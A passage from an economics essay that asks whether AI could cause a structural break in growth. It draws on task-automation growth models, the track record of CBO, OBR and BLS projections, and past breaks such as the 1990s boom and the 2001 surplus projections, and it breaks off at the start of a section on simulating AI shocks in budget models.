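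Jones and Tonetti also argue that automation caused most of the steady growth of the past. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in US business TFP up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure falls to 57 percent if they assume a lower elasticity. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call heroic. If the estimate is roughly right, AI could continue an old process without raising growth much, but growth would also depend heavily on the pace of automation, so a much faster pace would be a break.

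### AI that speeds up research

Acemoglu's calculation counts the savings from tasks AI takes over once. If AI also does research, it can raise the rate at which productivity improves. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from research spending, which is a fixed share of output, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. With the numbers they use, the equation simplifies to:

growth in ideas = constant × research spending ÷ (stock of ideas)³

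When the stock of ideas doubles, researchers need eight times the resources to keep it growing at the same rate. Growth speeds up on its own only if each 1 percent increase in ideas raises output, and with it research spending, by more than 3 percent.

Whether the feedback strengthens or dies out depends on who performs the tasks. In the version of the model fit to the whole US business sector, 1 percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive and machines 4.1 percent more productive. The feedback therefore dies out if people do everything but strengthens with each round if machines do, and in that case the extra output also pays for more machines. Today's economy lies between the two, and the weak links keep its response closer to the 0.5 percent figure for people than the number of automated tasks would suggest.

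Jones and Tonetti then consider whether the last tasks can be automated. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people become more productive at their remaining tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth has no upper limit.

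### The premise that decides

The two sides mostly agree on the equations but disagree about whether any essential tasks will remain that only people can do, and how quickly AI will take over those that only people can do now. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation much sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

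For a ten-year projection, the speed of automation matters more than how many tasks are eventually automated. If people permanently kept 5 percent of tasks, the economy could still grow several times faster than any baseline while AI took over the rest. An economy heading for full automation could look ordinary for decades. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years.

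GDP figures therefore can't settle the question in time to help an agency. The model's fit to the past can't either, because, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge, the data since 1950 are consistent with both outcomes. More useful evidence would come from the tasks they name as hard to automate, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient through the night. If machines began doing these tasks cheaply, and customers and regulators accepted it, the main theoretical reason to expect gradual change would be gone, whatever the growth rate that year.

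## How accurate official projections have been

Theory does not settle whether AI will cause a structural break, but anyone can compare past projections with what happened. CBO, the OBR and BLS publish these comparisons for their own projections, showing how large the errors usually are and in which direction.

### CBO's growth forecasts

CBO (2023) compared the economic forecasts it has published each winter since 1976 with later data, over the first two and first five years of each forecast. It also compared its errors with those of the president's Administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The July update, CBO (2025), added the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

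CBO defines an error as projected average growth minus actual average growth. In January 2017 it projected growth of 2.2 percent a year for 2017 and 2018. Actual growth was 2.6 percent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points. The average error measures bias and is positive when projections tend to be too high. The average absolute error ignores the sign and measures the typical size of an error. The root mean square error squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more.

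The table gives the 2023 results for real output growth, in percentage points a year. It covers 42 two-year forecasts and 40 five-year forecasts.

| Forecaster and horizon | Average error | Average absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, two years | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Administration, two years | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Blue Chip, two years | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CBO, five years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
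| Administration, five years | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Blue Chip, five years | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

CBO's projections were slightly more accurate than the Administration's and about as accurate as those of private forecasters. The five-year errors are smaller per year than the two-year errors, but they accumulate for longer. An error of 1.3 percentage points a year leaves output about 2.6 percent off after two years, while an error of 1.1 points a year leaves it about 5.6 percent off after five. If AI raised growth by 2 points a year for five years, CBO's error would be nearly twice its usual size.

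CBO tended to underpredict growth in the 1980s and 1990s and has tended to overpredict it since 2000. These errors roughly cancel out, which is why the average error is near zero. But within each period the forecasts tended to miss in the same direction year after year, much as the theory of location shifts would predict.

The largest errors cluster around recessions, and CBO gives three reasons for this. Forecasters rarely see a recession coming, partly because outside shocks such as the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 often cause them, and they may not know one has begun until well afterwards. Once it has begun, they can't tell how deep or long it will be. Recoveries were rapid until the early 1990s and have been much slower since, so forecasters have expected too much growth after each downturn. They would have the same trouble predicting when an AI shock would start, how large it would be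 and how long it would last.

CBO also attributes some forecast errors to three changes in the trend of labour productivity, in 1974, 1997 and 2006. It notes that forecasters can easily identify the causes of such changes only several years later. Private forecasters missed the changes too, so a government could not have avoided the errors by using the private consensus.

Errors in growth projections lead to errors in budget projections. CBO (2026) reports that its projections for the coming budget year have missed revenue by an average of 6 percent and spending by 3 percent. A 6 percent miss on its 2027 revenue projection would be about $350 billion. An economy 10 percent larger than projected would bring in about $590 billion extra (calculated in the first section), and an average miss is more than half that amount. One year's tax receipts would therefore be weak evidence of a break.

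### The OBR's borrowing and productivity forecasts

The OBR evaluates a few forecasts at a time. In June 2026 it checked three against results for the financial year 2024–25. One was its central scenario from July 2020, which was broadly right about borrowing, but by luck. The others were its March 2023 and March 2024 forecasts, made two years and one year ahead.

The government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25. The OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and still only £87 billion a year later. The March 2023 forecast overestimated real growth and the March 2024 forecast underestimated it. Both greatly underestimated nominal GDP, because prices and wages rose more than expected after the 2022 energy shock. High inflation and interest rates then raised spending, and ministers added to it in the autumn of 2024. The OBR could not have allowed for the ministers' decisions, because it must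 base its forecasts on stated policy.

The energy shock explains a year or two of poor forecasts, but the OBR's productivity forecasts were too high for much longer. After 2010 it repeatedly expected British productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, but growth did not recover. If a forecaster assumes productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year and it is instead 0.4 percent, Britain's average since 2020, output per hour is about 4 percent below forecast after five years.

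In November 2025 the OBR cut its assumption for trend productivity growth from 1.3 percent to 1.0 percent. By its own rule of thumb, productivity growth half a point below forecast could add £40 billion to borrowing, so a cut of 0.3 points could add roughly £24 billion. The new figure is still more than twice the rate of the past six years, so the OBR still assumes that productivity growth will recover.

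The OBR cut its productivity forecast just as claims about AI were growing. People who favour continuity can reasonably argue that it had spent 15 years forecasting an improvement that never came, and that adding a large boost for AI would have repeated the mistake. They can also argue that it was right to give more weight to the productivity data than to enthusiasm about AI.

People who expect a break can cite the same record. British productivity growth fell abruptly in about 2008, and the OBR was still lowering its estimate of trend growth 17 years later. If AI raised growth as abruptly as the crisis lowered it, the OBR might underestimate growth for years. It would also start from a lower trend estimate than before.

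The second argument seems to me to fit the evidence more closely, though it's easy to take it too far.

The OBR's errors are evidence of how an official forecast behaves after a break, but not that AI will cause one. The OBR also had a special reason for delay, because it expected the slump to end and each year of weak data could have been the last.

### BLS's ten-year projections

BLS evaluates its projections after the ten-year projection period ends and compares them with a naive model, a simple rule that needs no analysis. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the naive rule for GDP extends the average growth of CBO's potential output over the previous decade. The rule for occupations keeps each one's share of total jobs unchanged.

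The table combines the separate editions for each decade of BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* and *Macro Projections Evaluation*. The job growth figures for 2006–16 come from *Occupations that Grew Faster than Projected, 2006–16* (2019), a Demo Memo blog post about the evaluation. The GDP columns show how far each projection ended above or below CBO's later estimate of potential GDP.

| Decade | Job growth, projected (percent) | Job growth, actual (percent) | GDP error, BLS (percent) | GDP error, naive (percent) | Job-mix error, BLS (points) | Job-mix error, naive (points) |
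|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 13.0 | 3.4 | +7.3 | +12.3 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4 | 3.6 | +20.0 | +24.7 | – | – |
| 2008–18 | 10.1 | 6.7 | +6.5 | +21.4 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8 | 13.2 | −0.5 | +2.9 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5 | 12.9 | – | – | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS projected too many jobs for the three ten-year periods that ended soon after the 2007–09 recession and too few for the next two. Its projections of ten-year job growth were off by an average of 5.7 percentage points. BLS now projects growth of 3.5 percent, or 5.9 million jobs, for 2025–35. An average-sized error would be nearly 10 million jobs, more than the projected increase.

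The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) beat the naive GDP rule in all four decades shown, but lost to it in 2002–12, when BLS put GDP 4.9 percent above potential and the naive rule put it 3.6 percent above. For industries, the naive rule is a straight line through the previous ten years. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that its projection of wage and salary jobs outside farming in 2024 was 6 percent too low, while the straight line was 13 percent too low. The straight line was easy to beat, though, because those ten years included the recession.

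### Direction and size of occupational change

For 2014–24, BLS got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups, which matches 19 of the 22 major groups. But 18 of the 22 groups grew, so projecting growth for every group would have been right for only one fewer group than BLS.

A student choosing a course needs to know which occupations will grow faster than the rest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) got this right for 58 percent of occupations in its 2004–14 evaluation and 52 percent in its 2008–18 evaluation, not much better than a coin toss. The figure was 67 percent for 2012–22, but that evaluation scored broad groups, which are easier to project than single occupations.

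The job-mix error in the table measures size as well as direction. BLS adds up the gaps between each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs. If it projected that cooks would hold 2 percent of jobs and they held 2.5 percent, cooks would add 0.5 points. The naive rule assumes no change in shares, so its error equals the total change in the job mix. BLS's error was 4 to 13 percent smaller.

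Most of the remaining error seems to come from projecting too little change. The share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by about 2.1 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, and BLS's projection missed 1.4 points of that decline, or about two-thirds. It missed a similar proportion of the rise in the share of computer and mathematical jobs. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction of occupational change right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. BLS projected that data scientist jobs would grow by 23 percent, and they grew by 553 percent.

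If that factor applied to the current edition, the economy would lose between 1.5 and 2.3 million office and administrative support jobs, rather than the projected 752,100. This is a rough guess, because Heppner's factor describes the whole job mix. But if 2 million office jobs were lost by 2035, the projection's error would be ordinary for BLS and wouldn't by itself show that AI had caused a break.

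The tendency is old. BLS had projected that total employment would rise by 15 percent from 1984 to 1995, but it rose by 22 percent (BLS 1999). Veneri (1997) found that the same projections correctly predicted the direction of change for all nine major occupational groups but were too conservative for many detailed occupations. As in earlier evaluations, the largest source of error was the projected change in how industries use each occupation. BLS projects those changes by adjusting its staffing patterns, and it makes most of its allowances for AI in the same way.

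Using more judgement has not always made projections more accurate. BLS's projections from the early 1970s extended past rates of change in occupations' shares of employment. Bishop and Carter, in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?*, found that these were accurate, but that later projections for the 1980s projected too few high-skill jobs.

### Testing BLS's claim about continuity

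The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes that its assumption of steady technological progress "has generally proven strong", partly because employers and workers take time to adopt new technology. Its explanations for past errors mostly support this claim. BLS attributes its errors in the decades since 2004 to the 2007–09 recession, the slow recovery, changes in the share of people who work, and the pandemic. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010) found that BLS had beaten the naive models overall, and that its errors were partly due to the housing bubble and rising oil prices. That decade included the productivity boom that began in 1997, so the method worked reasonably well during the closest thing in the record to a sudden improvement in technology.

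The GDP record supports the claim much less well. In 2006, BLS projected 2016 GDP about 20 percent above potential. BLS's *Macro Projections* page explains that the recession revealed structural changes the agency had not foreseen, and that growth before the recession had hidden a slowdown in potential output. It attributes much of the slowdown to falling participation in the labour force, but CBO dates a lasting fall in productivity growth to 2006. Past productivity growth was a poor guide to the next ten years, and it led BLS to project too much growth, whereas people now worry about projecting too little.

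The claim is therefore right in a limited sense. New technology has not yet made a BLS projection of the whole economy badly wrong, plausibly because adoption has been slow. BLS's occupational projections are only a little more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, and their errors are mostly about how much change to expect. This record is not strong for a user who wants total GDP within a few percent or a list of the fastest-growing jobs.

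### The Social Security Trustees' assumptions

The Trustees' 75-year projections are harder to judge, since one made in 1990 runs until 2065. One partial test is whether productivity growth has stayed within the Trustees' long-run range of 1.33 to 1.93 percent a year. It was well above that range from 1969 to 1973 and below it from 1973 to 1979. Neither period proves the range wrong, because fast and slow periods can average out over 75 years. But the retirement fund is due to run out of reserves in 2032, and six years may be too short for them to average out.

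Wages matter more directly to Social Security because they are the base for payroll taxes, and CBO's wage forecasts are a rough guide. Over five years, CBO overestimated the growth of total wages and salaries by an average of 0.9 points a year, and the Administration by 1.0. At that rate, total wages after five years are about 4.5 percent lower than projected. Lower-than-expected inflation probably explains about half a point of CBO's error, since CBO overestimated nominal output growth by 0.7 points a year but real growth by only 0.2. Lower inflation also reduces yearly benefit increases, so the harm to Social Security's finances would be smaller than the wage error alone implies.

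### What the evaluations leave out

These evaluations measure bias and the normal size of errors well. They are less useful for judging how a projection would perform in a shock larger than any they cover, and the agencies have made them even less useful for this by leaving out some shocks that did occur.

BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections, because the pandemic had distorted the data for 2020. According to BLS's *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, it also didn't evaluate its labour force and GDP projections for 2014–24. The OBR replaced its March 2020 forecast with the July 2020 scenario, because it had made the March forecast before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. Leaving out such cases makes sense for an agency that wants to improve its methods, since it can learn little from having failed to foresee a virus, but they are the cases that show how far a projection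 can miss when the world changes abruptly. CBO does include 2020 in its evaluations.

BLS also recommends comparing its GDP projections with potential output instead of actual output, so that a recession in the final year doesn't make a sound long-run projection look bad. But the comparison can't show whether the economy failed to return to full employment, because both figures assume that it did. If AI left millions of people out of work in 2035 and CBO's estimate of potential output didn't yet reflect this, BLS's GDP projection could still look accurate.

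The samples are also smaller than they look. CBO's 40 five-year forecasts overlap and cover only about nine separate five-year periods. The US economy didn't grow by more than 6 percent a year, about three times its usual rate, in any of the nine. But if the chance of such a surge were 28 percent in any five-year period, nine periods in a row would still pass without one about 5 percent of the time, so CBO's record can't rule out odds of nearly that size. A longer history would narrow the range of plausible odds only if the odds in the past were the same as they are now, and people who expect an AI discontinuity deny that they are.

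## What happened at past structural breaks

Average forecast errors combine ordinary years with the few in which the economy changed course, and they reveal little about how long forecasters take to notice a break or what lawmakers do with the wrong forecasts in the meantime. Five episodes since 1970 are more informative: the productivity slowdown after 1973, the acceleration after 1995, the loss of manufacturing jobs after 2000, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020.

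### The productivity slowdown after 1973

In late 1972, long-range projections for US Social Security assumed that wages would grow by 5 percent a year and prices by 2.75 percent, according to *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a history by Kelley and Humphreys, two former congressional staff members. Wages would outpace prices by about 2.25 percentage points a year, roughly the rate of productivity growth over the previous two decades.

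The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that growth in potential output per member of the labour force fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1951–1973 to 0.7 percent in 1974–1981. The slowdown was harder to see in GDP because baby boomers and women were joining the workforce in large numbers. Growth in total potential output fell by less than half as much, from 3.9 to 3.2 percent a year.

Forecasters adjusted gradually. A learning rate of about 0.1, which matched published trend estimates reasonably well in the 1970s, implies that a forecaster had recognised only about 40 percent of the fall after five years.

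The delay did serious damage at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which sets interest rates partly by judging how far output is from potential. A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 makes the link explicit:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Suppose inflation is 6 percent and output is at its potential. The rule gives an interest rate of 10 percent. But if officials have missed three years of the slowdown, they think potential output is about 4.5 percent higher than it is. They therefore estimate an output gap of −4.5 percent, and the rule gives 7.75 percent. At that rate, borrowing is too cheap, spending grows too fast and inflation rises.

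Something like this happened in the 1970s. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied Taylor's rule to the figures that the Commerce Department had published at the time and got interest rates close to those the Fed set. Economists had promoted such rules as a way to steady the economy without repeating that decade's inflation, but Orphanides called that conclusion misguided in *The quest for prosperity without inflation*. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) pointed out in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* that, if he is right, the Fed would be taking a risk by using the rule to guide its exit from the emergency measures of 2008 and 2009.

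Wrong data were only part of the cause. Fed officials also gave full employment a high priority, and they thought the economy could sustain lower unemployment than it could. Taylor's rule represents that priority as a weight of 0.5 on the output gap. A smaller weight reduces the effect of errors in estimating potential output. With a weight of 0.1, the same mistake would have lowered the interest rate by less than half a point.

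### The Social Security formula of 1972

Congress had meanwhile written a growth assumption into pension law. Until 1972, Social Security's actuaries made "static" projections, which assumed that wages and prices would never rise. Wages did rise, so tax income kept exceeding the projections, and Congress spent the surplus on benefit increases every few years. In 1972 Congress switched to projections that included future wage growth. These showed so much extra income that Congress could raise benefits by 20 percent, promise automatic increases to match inflation, and still hold tax rates down in the early years.

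On 28 June 1972, Senator Frank Church attached the package to a bill raising the federal debt limit, and both houses passed it two days later. According to Kelley and Humphreys, the committees that would normally have studied the new assumptions never considered them. Critics in business and Congress had warned that the programme's finances would now depend on finely tuned economic assumptions.

The formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. A new retiree's pension was a percentage of average past wages. Inflation pushed up the wages, and the law also raised the percentage in line with prices. A worker with average wages of $500 a month and a rate of 50 percent would get a pension of $250. If prices and wages both rose by 10 percent, the next retiree would have average wages of $550 and a rate of 55 percent, giving a pension of $302.50, or 21 percent more. Actual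 increases were smaller, because the average included earlier years and the formula paid a lower percentage on higher earnings. At the inflation rate Congress expected, the programme's accounts still balanced.

Inflation reached 6.2 percent in 1973 and nearly twice that in 1974. Social Security's estimated 75-year shortfall rose from zero in late 1972 to 0.56 percent of taxable wages in late 1973 and 2.98 percent in May 1974. Closing the May 1974 shortfall would have required raising tax rates by 27 percent. In January 1975 a panel of outside experts under William Hsiao estimated that the increase would have to be 55 percent. The panel attributed about half of the problem to the benefit formula and the other half to lower birth rates, so the programme would have had a shortfall even if inflation had stayed low.

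Fixing the formula took much longer than diagnosing it. In March 1975, an advisory council recommended adjusting each worker's past wages for wage growth and leaving the percentages alone, which is essentially what Congress eventually did. President Ford sent Congress a bill in June 1976, but members ran out of time before the election. Congress passed the fix, along with tax increases, in December 1977, more than three years after the Trustees' warning. It applied to people who turned 62 in 1979 or later.

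The repair also depended on a projection. The new formula was supposed to pay about 5 percent less than the old one at first. But inflation again ran far above the assumptions, and the automatic increases from 1979 to 1981 were 9.9, 14.3 and 11.2 percent. Many people born in 1916, who kept the old formula, ended up with much larger pensions than people with similar earnings born in 1917. A federal commission was still studying complaints about the gap in the 1990s.

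### The acceleration after 1995

At the next break, growth sped up. The US economy grew by 4.4 percent a year from mid-1995 to mid-2000, compared with 2.8 percent between 1974 and 1995. Investment in computers and communications equipment drove much of the increase. The table, from the Congressional Budget Office's January 2001 outlook, gives the average growth that three forecasters projected for the following decade in each year's edition.

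| Published | Period | CBO (percent a year) | Blue Chip (percent a year) | Clinton administration (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1997–2006 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1998 | 1998–2007 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1999 | 1999–2008 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2001 | 2001–2010 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

By January 1999, more than three years into the boom, CBO had raised its projection by only 0.2 percentage points, and private forecasters were no quicker to raise theirs. About 0.3 points of the next year's jump in CBO's projection came from a change in the statistics, which began to count software as part of GDP.

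The Bureau of Labor Statistics was also late, and its revision was more abrupt. It projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year for 1996–2006 and 1.4 percent for 1998–2008, but the actual rates were 2.8 and 2.5 percent. It then projected 2.8 percent for 2000–10, which was close to the actual 2.5 percent, according to its later evaluation.

In 2001, CBO projected that capital services would grow by 5.2 percent a year until 2011, faster than the 5.0 percent of the boom itself. Six months earlier it had assumed 3.9 percent. Most of the increase came from a better way of measuring how much computers contribute to output, which CBO adopted because newer data supported it. But CBO made the revision just as the investment boom was ending. It thought a mild slowdown more likely than a recession, and a recession began within months.

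Small changes in projected growth had large effects on the budget outlook. Between July 2000 and January 2001, CBO raised projected growth by about 0.2 points a year and lowered its forecast of interest rates. These revisions added $980 billion to projected surpluses over ten years. CBO projected total surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, enough to pay off by 2006 all the federal debt that the Treasury could redeem.

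CBO told senators that actual results would almost certainly differ from its projections. It estimated a small probability of a deficit in 2006 even if Congress passed no new laws. It also said it could not yet judge the accuracy of its ten-year projections because it had started making them only in 1992. In May 2001 Congress passed a large tax cut.

### Where the $5.6 trillion went

About $4 trillion of the projected surplus disappeared within a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2002) attributed roughly 60 percent of the drop to new laws and the rest to the recession and other changes. *The New CBO Projections*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, found that the tax cut alone accounted for 41 percent. By January 2005, CBO was projecting a ten-year deficit of $2.6 trillion. *Baseline Budget Projections* (Labonte, 2008) attributed about a third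 of the change by then to technical revisions, mostly because tax receipts had grown less than the models predicted.

The final gap was far larger, at $11.8 trillion. The government ran deficits totaling about $6.2 trillion over the ten years. The table adds up the yearly figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Changes in CBO's Baseline Projections Since January 2001* (2011), where the last year's result was still an estimate.

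| Years | Projected surplus ($bn) | Economic and technical changes ($bn) | New laws ($bn) | Actual balance ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–05 | 1,502 | −1,192 | −1,576 | −1,267 |
| 2006–08 | 1,713 | −218 | −2,363 | −868 |
| 2009–11 | 2,395 | −1,920 | −4,581 | −4,106 |
| All ten years | 5,610 | −3,329 | −8,520 | −6,239 |

New laws account for 72 percent of the swing from projected surplus to actual deficit, and the economy and technical errors account for 28 percent. *Source of Deficit 2002-2011*, from Senator Grassley's office, uses CBO's updated figures of June 2012 and puts the share from the economy and technical errors at 27.5 percent. With no new laws, the government would have run a surplus of about $2.3 trillion by this accounting, so more than half of the projected surplus would still not have appeared.

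Almost all of the economic and technical error was in revenue, and it came in two bursts. The 2001 recession and the fall in the stock market opened a gap that had nearly closed by 2007, when the error was $11 billion. After the financial crisis hit, economic and technical changes cost $710 billion in 2009, exactly the surplus CBO had projected for that year.

CBO calls this split between new laws and the economy "only a very rough approximation" because it uses the cost estimate made when each law passed. For example, it counts the 2008 bank rescue at $189 billion, although CBO later put the cost at $19 billion. Some of the laws were also responses to the crisis. Counting the bank rescue and the stimulus laws of 2008 and 2009 as part of the economy's effect would shift about $850 billion away from new laws, leaving them with about 65 percent of the swing.

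The largest difficulty is that CBO's projection probably influenced the laws. Supporters of the 2001 tax cut could point to the projected $5.6 trillion surplus to argue that the country could afford it. If CBO had projected $2.3 trillion, Congress might have passed a smaller cut, or the same one. Nobody can test that, but counting the whole tax cut under "new laws" assumes the forecast had no effect on it.

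### Manufacturing after 2000

In November 2001, BLS projected that the US would add 22.2 million jobs over the decade to 2010 (Berman 2001, *Industry output and employment projections to 2010*). It expected manufacturing employment to rise very slightly, because the number of manufacturing jobs had stayed within a narrow range since the mid-1980s and BLS thought the sector's long decline had bottomed out.

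Manufacturing employment fell by a third, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010. It fell every year, and 3.4 million of the jobs were gone by 2007, before the financial crisis. In its evaluation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes the decline to the movement of labour-intensive work abroad, rapid productivity growth and the recession. The government's energy statistics agency had correctly projected a decline. The naive rule also did slightly better than BLS.

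Factory output kept growing in line with its long-run trend while the jobs disappeared, so it did not signal the losses. The next edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections still showed the goods-producing industries as a whole (factories, mines and construction) adding jobs to 2012. *Industry output and employment projections to 2014* (Berman 2005) finally projected a decline in manufacturing employment. That employment had been falling for five years by then and was already down 17 percent in 2004. BLS projected a fall of 0.6 percent a year from 2004 to 2014, but it later measured a fall of 1.6 percent a year.

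BLS points out that its projections still pointed jobseekers in the right direction, because they showed services growing much faster than manufacturing. That is a fair defence for students choosing a career, but the projections were less useful to people who already worked in furniture factories.

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied what happened to such workers in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed heavily with Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries did not. To rule out domestic causes, they measured the shock by the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

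In the places most exposed to Chinese imports, factory jobs disappeared and other local employers didn't hire enough people to replace them. Unemployment rose, and more people stopped looking for work. Wages fell outside manufacturing, partly because people who lost factory jobs had less to spend locally. Few people moved away. This contradicts the usual assumption that displaced workers find jobs in another industry or another town. *The China Shock* (2016), a later review by the same economists, found that wages and labor force participation in the exposed places were still depressed at least ten years after the shock began.

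Policy did little to help workers move. In the exposed places, spending on disability, retirement and medical benefits rose much more than spending on the federal programme for workers who lose jobs to trade.

The economists attributed only about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports, so technology and weak demand may account for much of the rest. Because they compared places with one another, they also couldn't measure whether jobs lost in North Carolina reappeared in Texas.

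Unemployment was back at 4.6 percent by 2006, as the full-employment anchor would predict, but the share of adults in the labour force had fallen from 67.1 to 66.2 percent, when BLS had projected 67.3. Some of the replacement work was temporary. Construction added about 900,000 jobs between 2000 and 2006, during the housing boom, and then lost more than 2 million by 2010. A projection that assumed displaced workers would find jobs therefore looked right for several years, partly because of the housing boom.

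### The financial crisis of 2008

Forecasters recognised the crisis within months. They took far longer to accept that the economy would not return to its earlier path.

BLS projected that GDP would grow 3.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, but it grew 1.5 percent a year. Its productivity projection was nearly right, and most of the error came from its assumptions about employment. BLS expected payroll jobs to grow by 1.4 percent a year, but they fell by 0.1 percent a year. It had assumed 4.0 percent unemployment in 2010, and the actual rate was 9.6 percent.

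The US recovery from the 2007–09 recession was slow, even with interest rates near zero and two rounds of stimulus. Employment took nearly seven years from the start of the recession to regain its old level, and the share of adults in the labour force fell from 66.0 percent in 2008 to 62.9 percent in 2014. Official forecasters nonetheless kept projecting a return to earlier growth rates, and Britain's OBR did so most persistently. In 2014 CBO reported that its projection of potential output for 2017 was about 7 percent lower than its 2007 projection. It attributed most of the reduction to trends that had begun before the recession but had been hidden by the boom.

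### The pandemic of 2020

In September 2020, BLS published projections for 2019–29 that started from 2019 data and left out the pandemic. They showed total employment rising from 162.8 million to 168.8 million. In February 2021 it took the unusual step of adding two scenarios, in which the pandemic had either a moderate or a strong lasting effect. Both assumed that many people would keep working from home. Restaurants, hotels, shops and builders of offices would therefore need fewer workers than in the original projections, while computing and medical research would need more.

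The scenarios were right that people would keep working from home and that restaurants and bars would lag. Restaurants and bars regained their pre-pandemic employment only in the autumn of 2023, more than a year after employers as a whole. But the scenarios included nothing like the hiring boom that followed. CBO, also in February 2021, expected total employment to return to its pre-pandemic level in 2024, but it did so in 2022. By 2024 it had reached 170 million, more than BLS's baseline had projected for 2029.

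Policy explains some of the difference. In March 2021 Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief law, which CBO could not have included in its projections a month earlier. Immigration also surged. Demand then exceeded supply, and inflation rose to its highest rate in four decades.

The pandemic scenarios are still the best precedent for how BLS might handle an AI shock. Analysts took about five months to add them, and could do so because they knew the cause and could list the industries it would affect. They chose the industries well but greatly underestimated total employment. An AI shock would be harder to model because AI might change work in almost every industry.

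### How far the episodes resemble an AI shock

Most of these breaks lowered growth or employment, whereas people who expect an AI discontinuity mostly expect higher output. When growth falls short of projections, governments have already promised benefits or tax cuts that they can't afford. When growth exceeds projections, as in the late 1990s, the budget improves by itself. Problems began then only when forecasters assumed the boom would continue through the next decade. An AI boom that moved income from wages to profits might improve the budget less than the 1990s boom did.

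None of the episodes comes close to the most extreme AI scenarios, in which output grows by 30 percent a year. The acceleration after 1995 is closer to a milder discontinuity, which adds 10 percent to output within five years. Growth of 4.4 percent a year for five years, instead of 2.8 percent, added about 8 percent to output, although some of that came from unemployment falling to an unsustainable 4.0 percent. The loss of manufacturing jobs was a larger shock to one kind of work than anything BLS now projects. If office and administrative support lost a third of its jobs in a decade, the loss would be about 6.4 million jobs, compared with 752,100 in the current baseline.

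Technology was the clear cause of only one of these breaks, the acceleration after 1995. It contributed to the manufacturing losses, and economists still disagree about why productivity slowed in 1973. How quickly forecasters recognize a break seems to depend less on the technology than on whether they can see the cause and measure its size. The virus was widely known at once. The internet was also widely known in 1996, but growth projections barely moved for three years because its effect on productivity had to show up in statistics that later needed large revisions. AI is as visible as the internet was, and its effect on productivity is about as hard to measure.

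The record also contains a good argument for leaving projections alone. If CBO had kept its 1997 projection of 2.1 percent growth, the projection would have been about 1.1 points a year too low for the decade to 2006 and about 0.6 points too high for the decade to 2010. The 3.0 percent it adopted in 2001, using the best data it had, was about 1.5 points too high for that second decade. A forecaster who raises the trend for AI late in a boom could repeat this mistake.

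The costliest errors came when Congress acted on an upward revision. In 1972, it used the new Social Security assumptions within months, then took more than five years to fix the resulting problems. It cut taxes four months after the January 2001 projection, and by 2005 CBO was projecting deficits for the same decade. The US economy is now more than three times as large in dollars as in 2000, so economic revisions as large relative to the economy as those CBO made between July 2000 and January 2001 would add roughly $3 trillion to a ten-year projection today. Congress could spend that money before anyone knew whether the growth would last.

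## What budget and economic models show when AI shocks are put into them

No past economic break closely resembles an AI shock, so economists have begun to simulate one. They take an agency's official baseline, change an assumption such as productivity growth, the number of people in work or the labour share, and recompute the budget. Everything else stays as the agency had it, including the tax code and the rules for projecting spending. This makes the results easy to compare, but some depend more on those rules than on the AI shock.

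Most of the studies report federal debt as a share of GDP, which changes from year to year like this:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + GDP growth) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is non-interest spending minus revenue, measured here as a share of GDP. Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5 percent and GDP grows by 4 percent a year, both including inflation. Before adding the primary deficit, debt falls to 99.5 percent of GDP after a year. If AI adds half a point to growth, debt falls to 99.0 percent. If AI also adds half a point to the interest rate, debt falls only to 99.5 percent, as it would have without AI. The extra growth then helps only if it reduces the primary deficit.

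### Half a point of extra productivity growth

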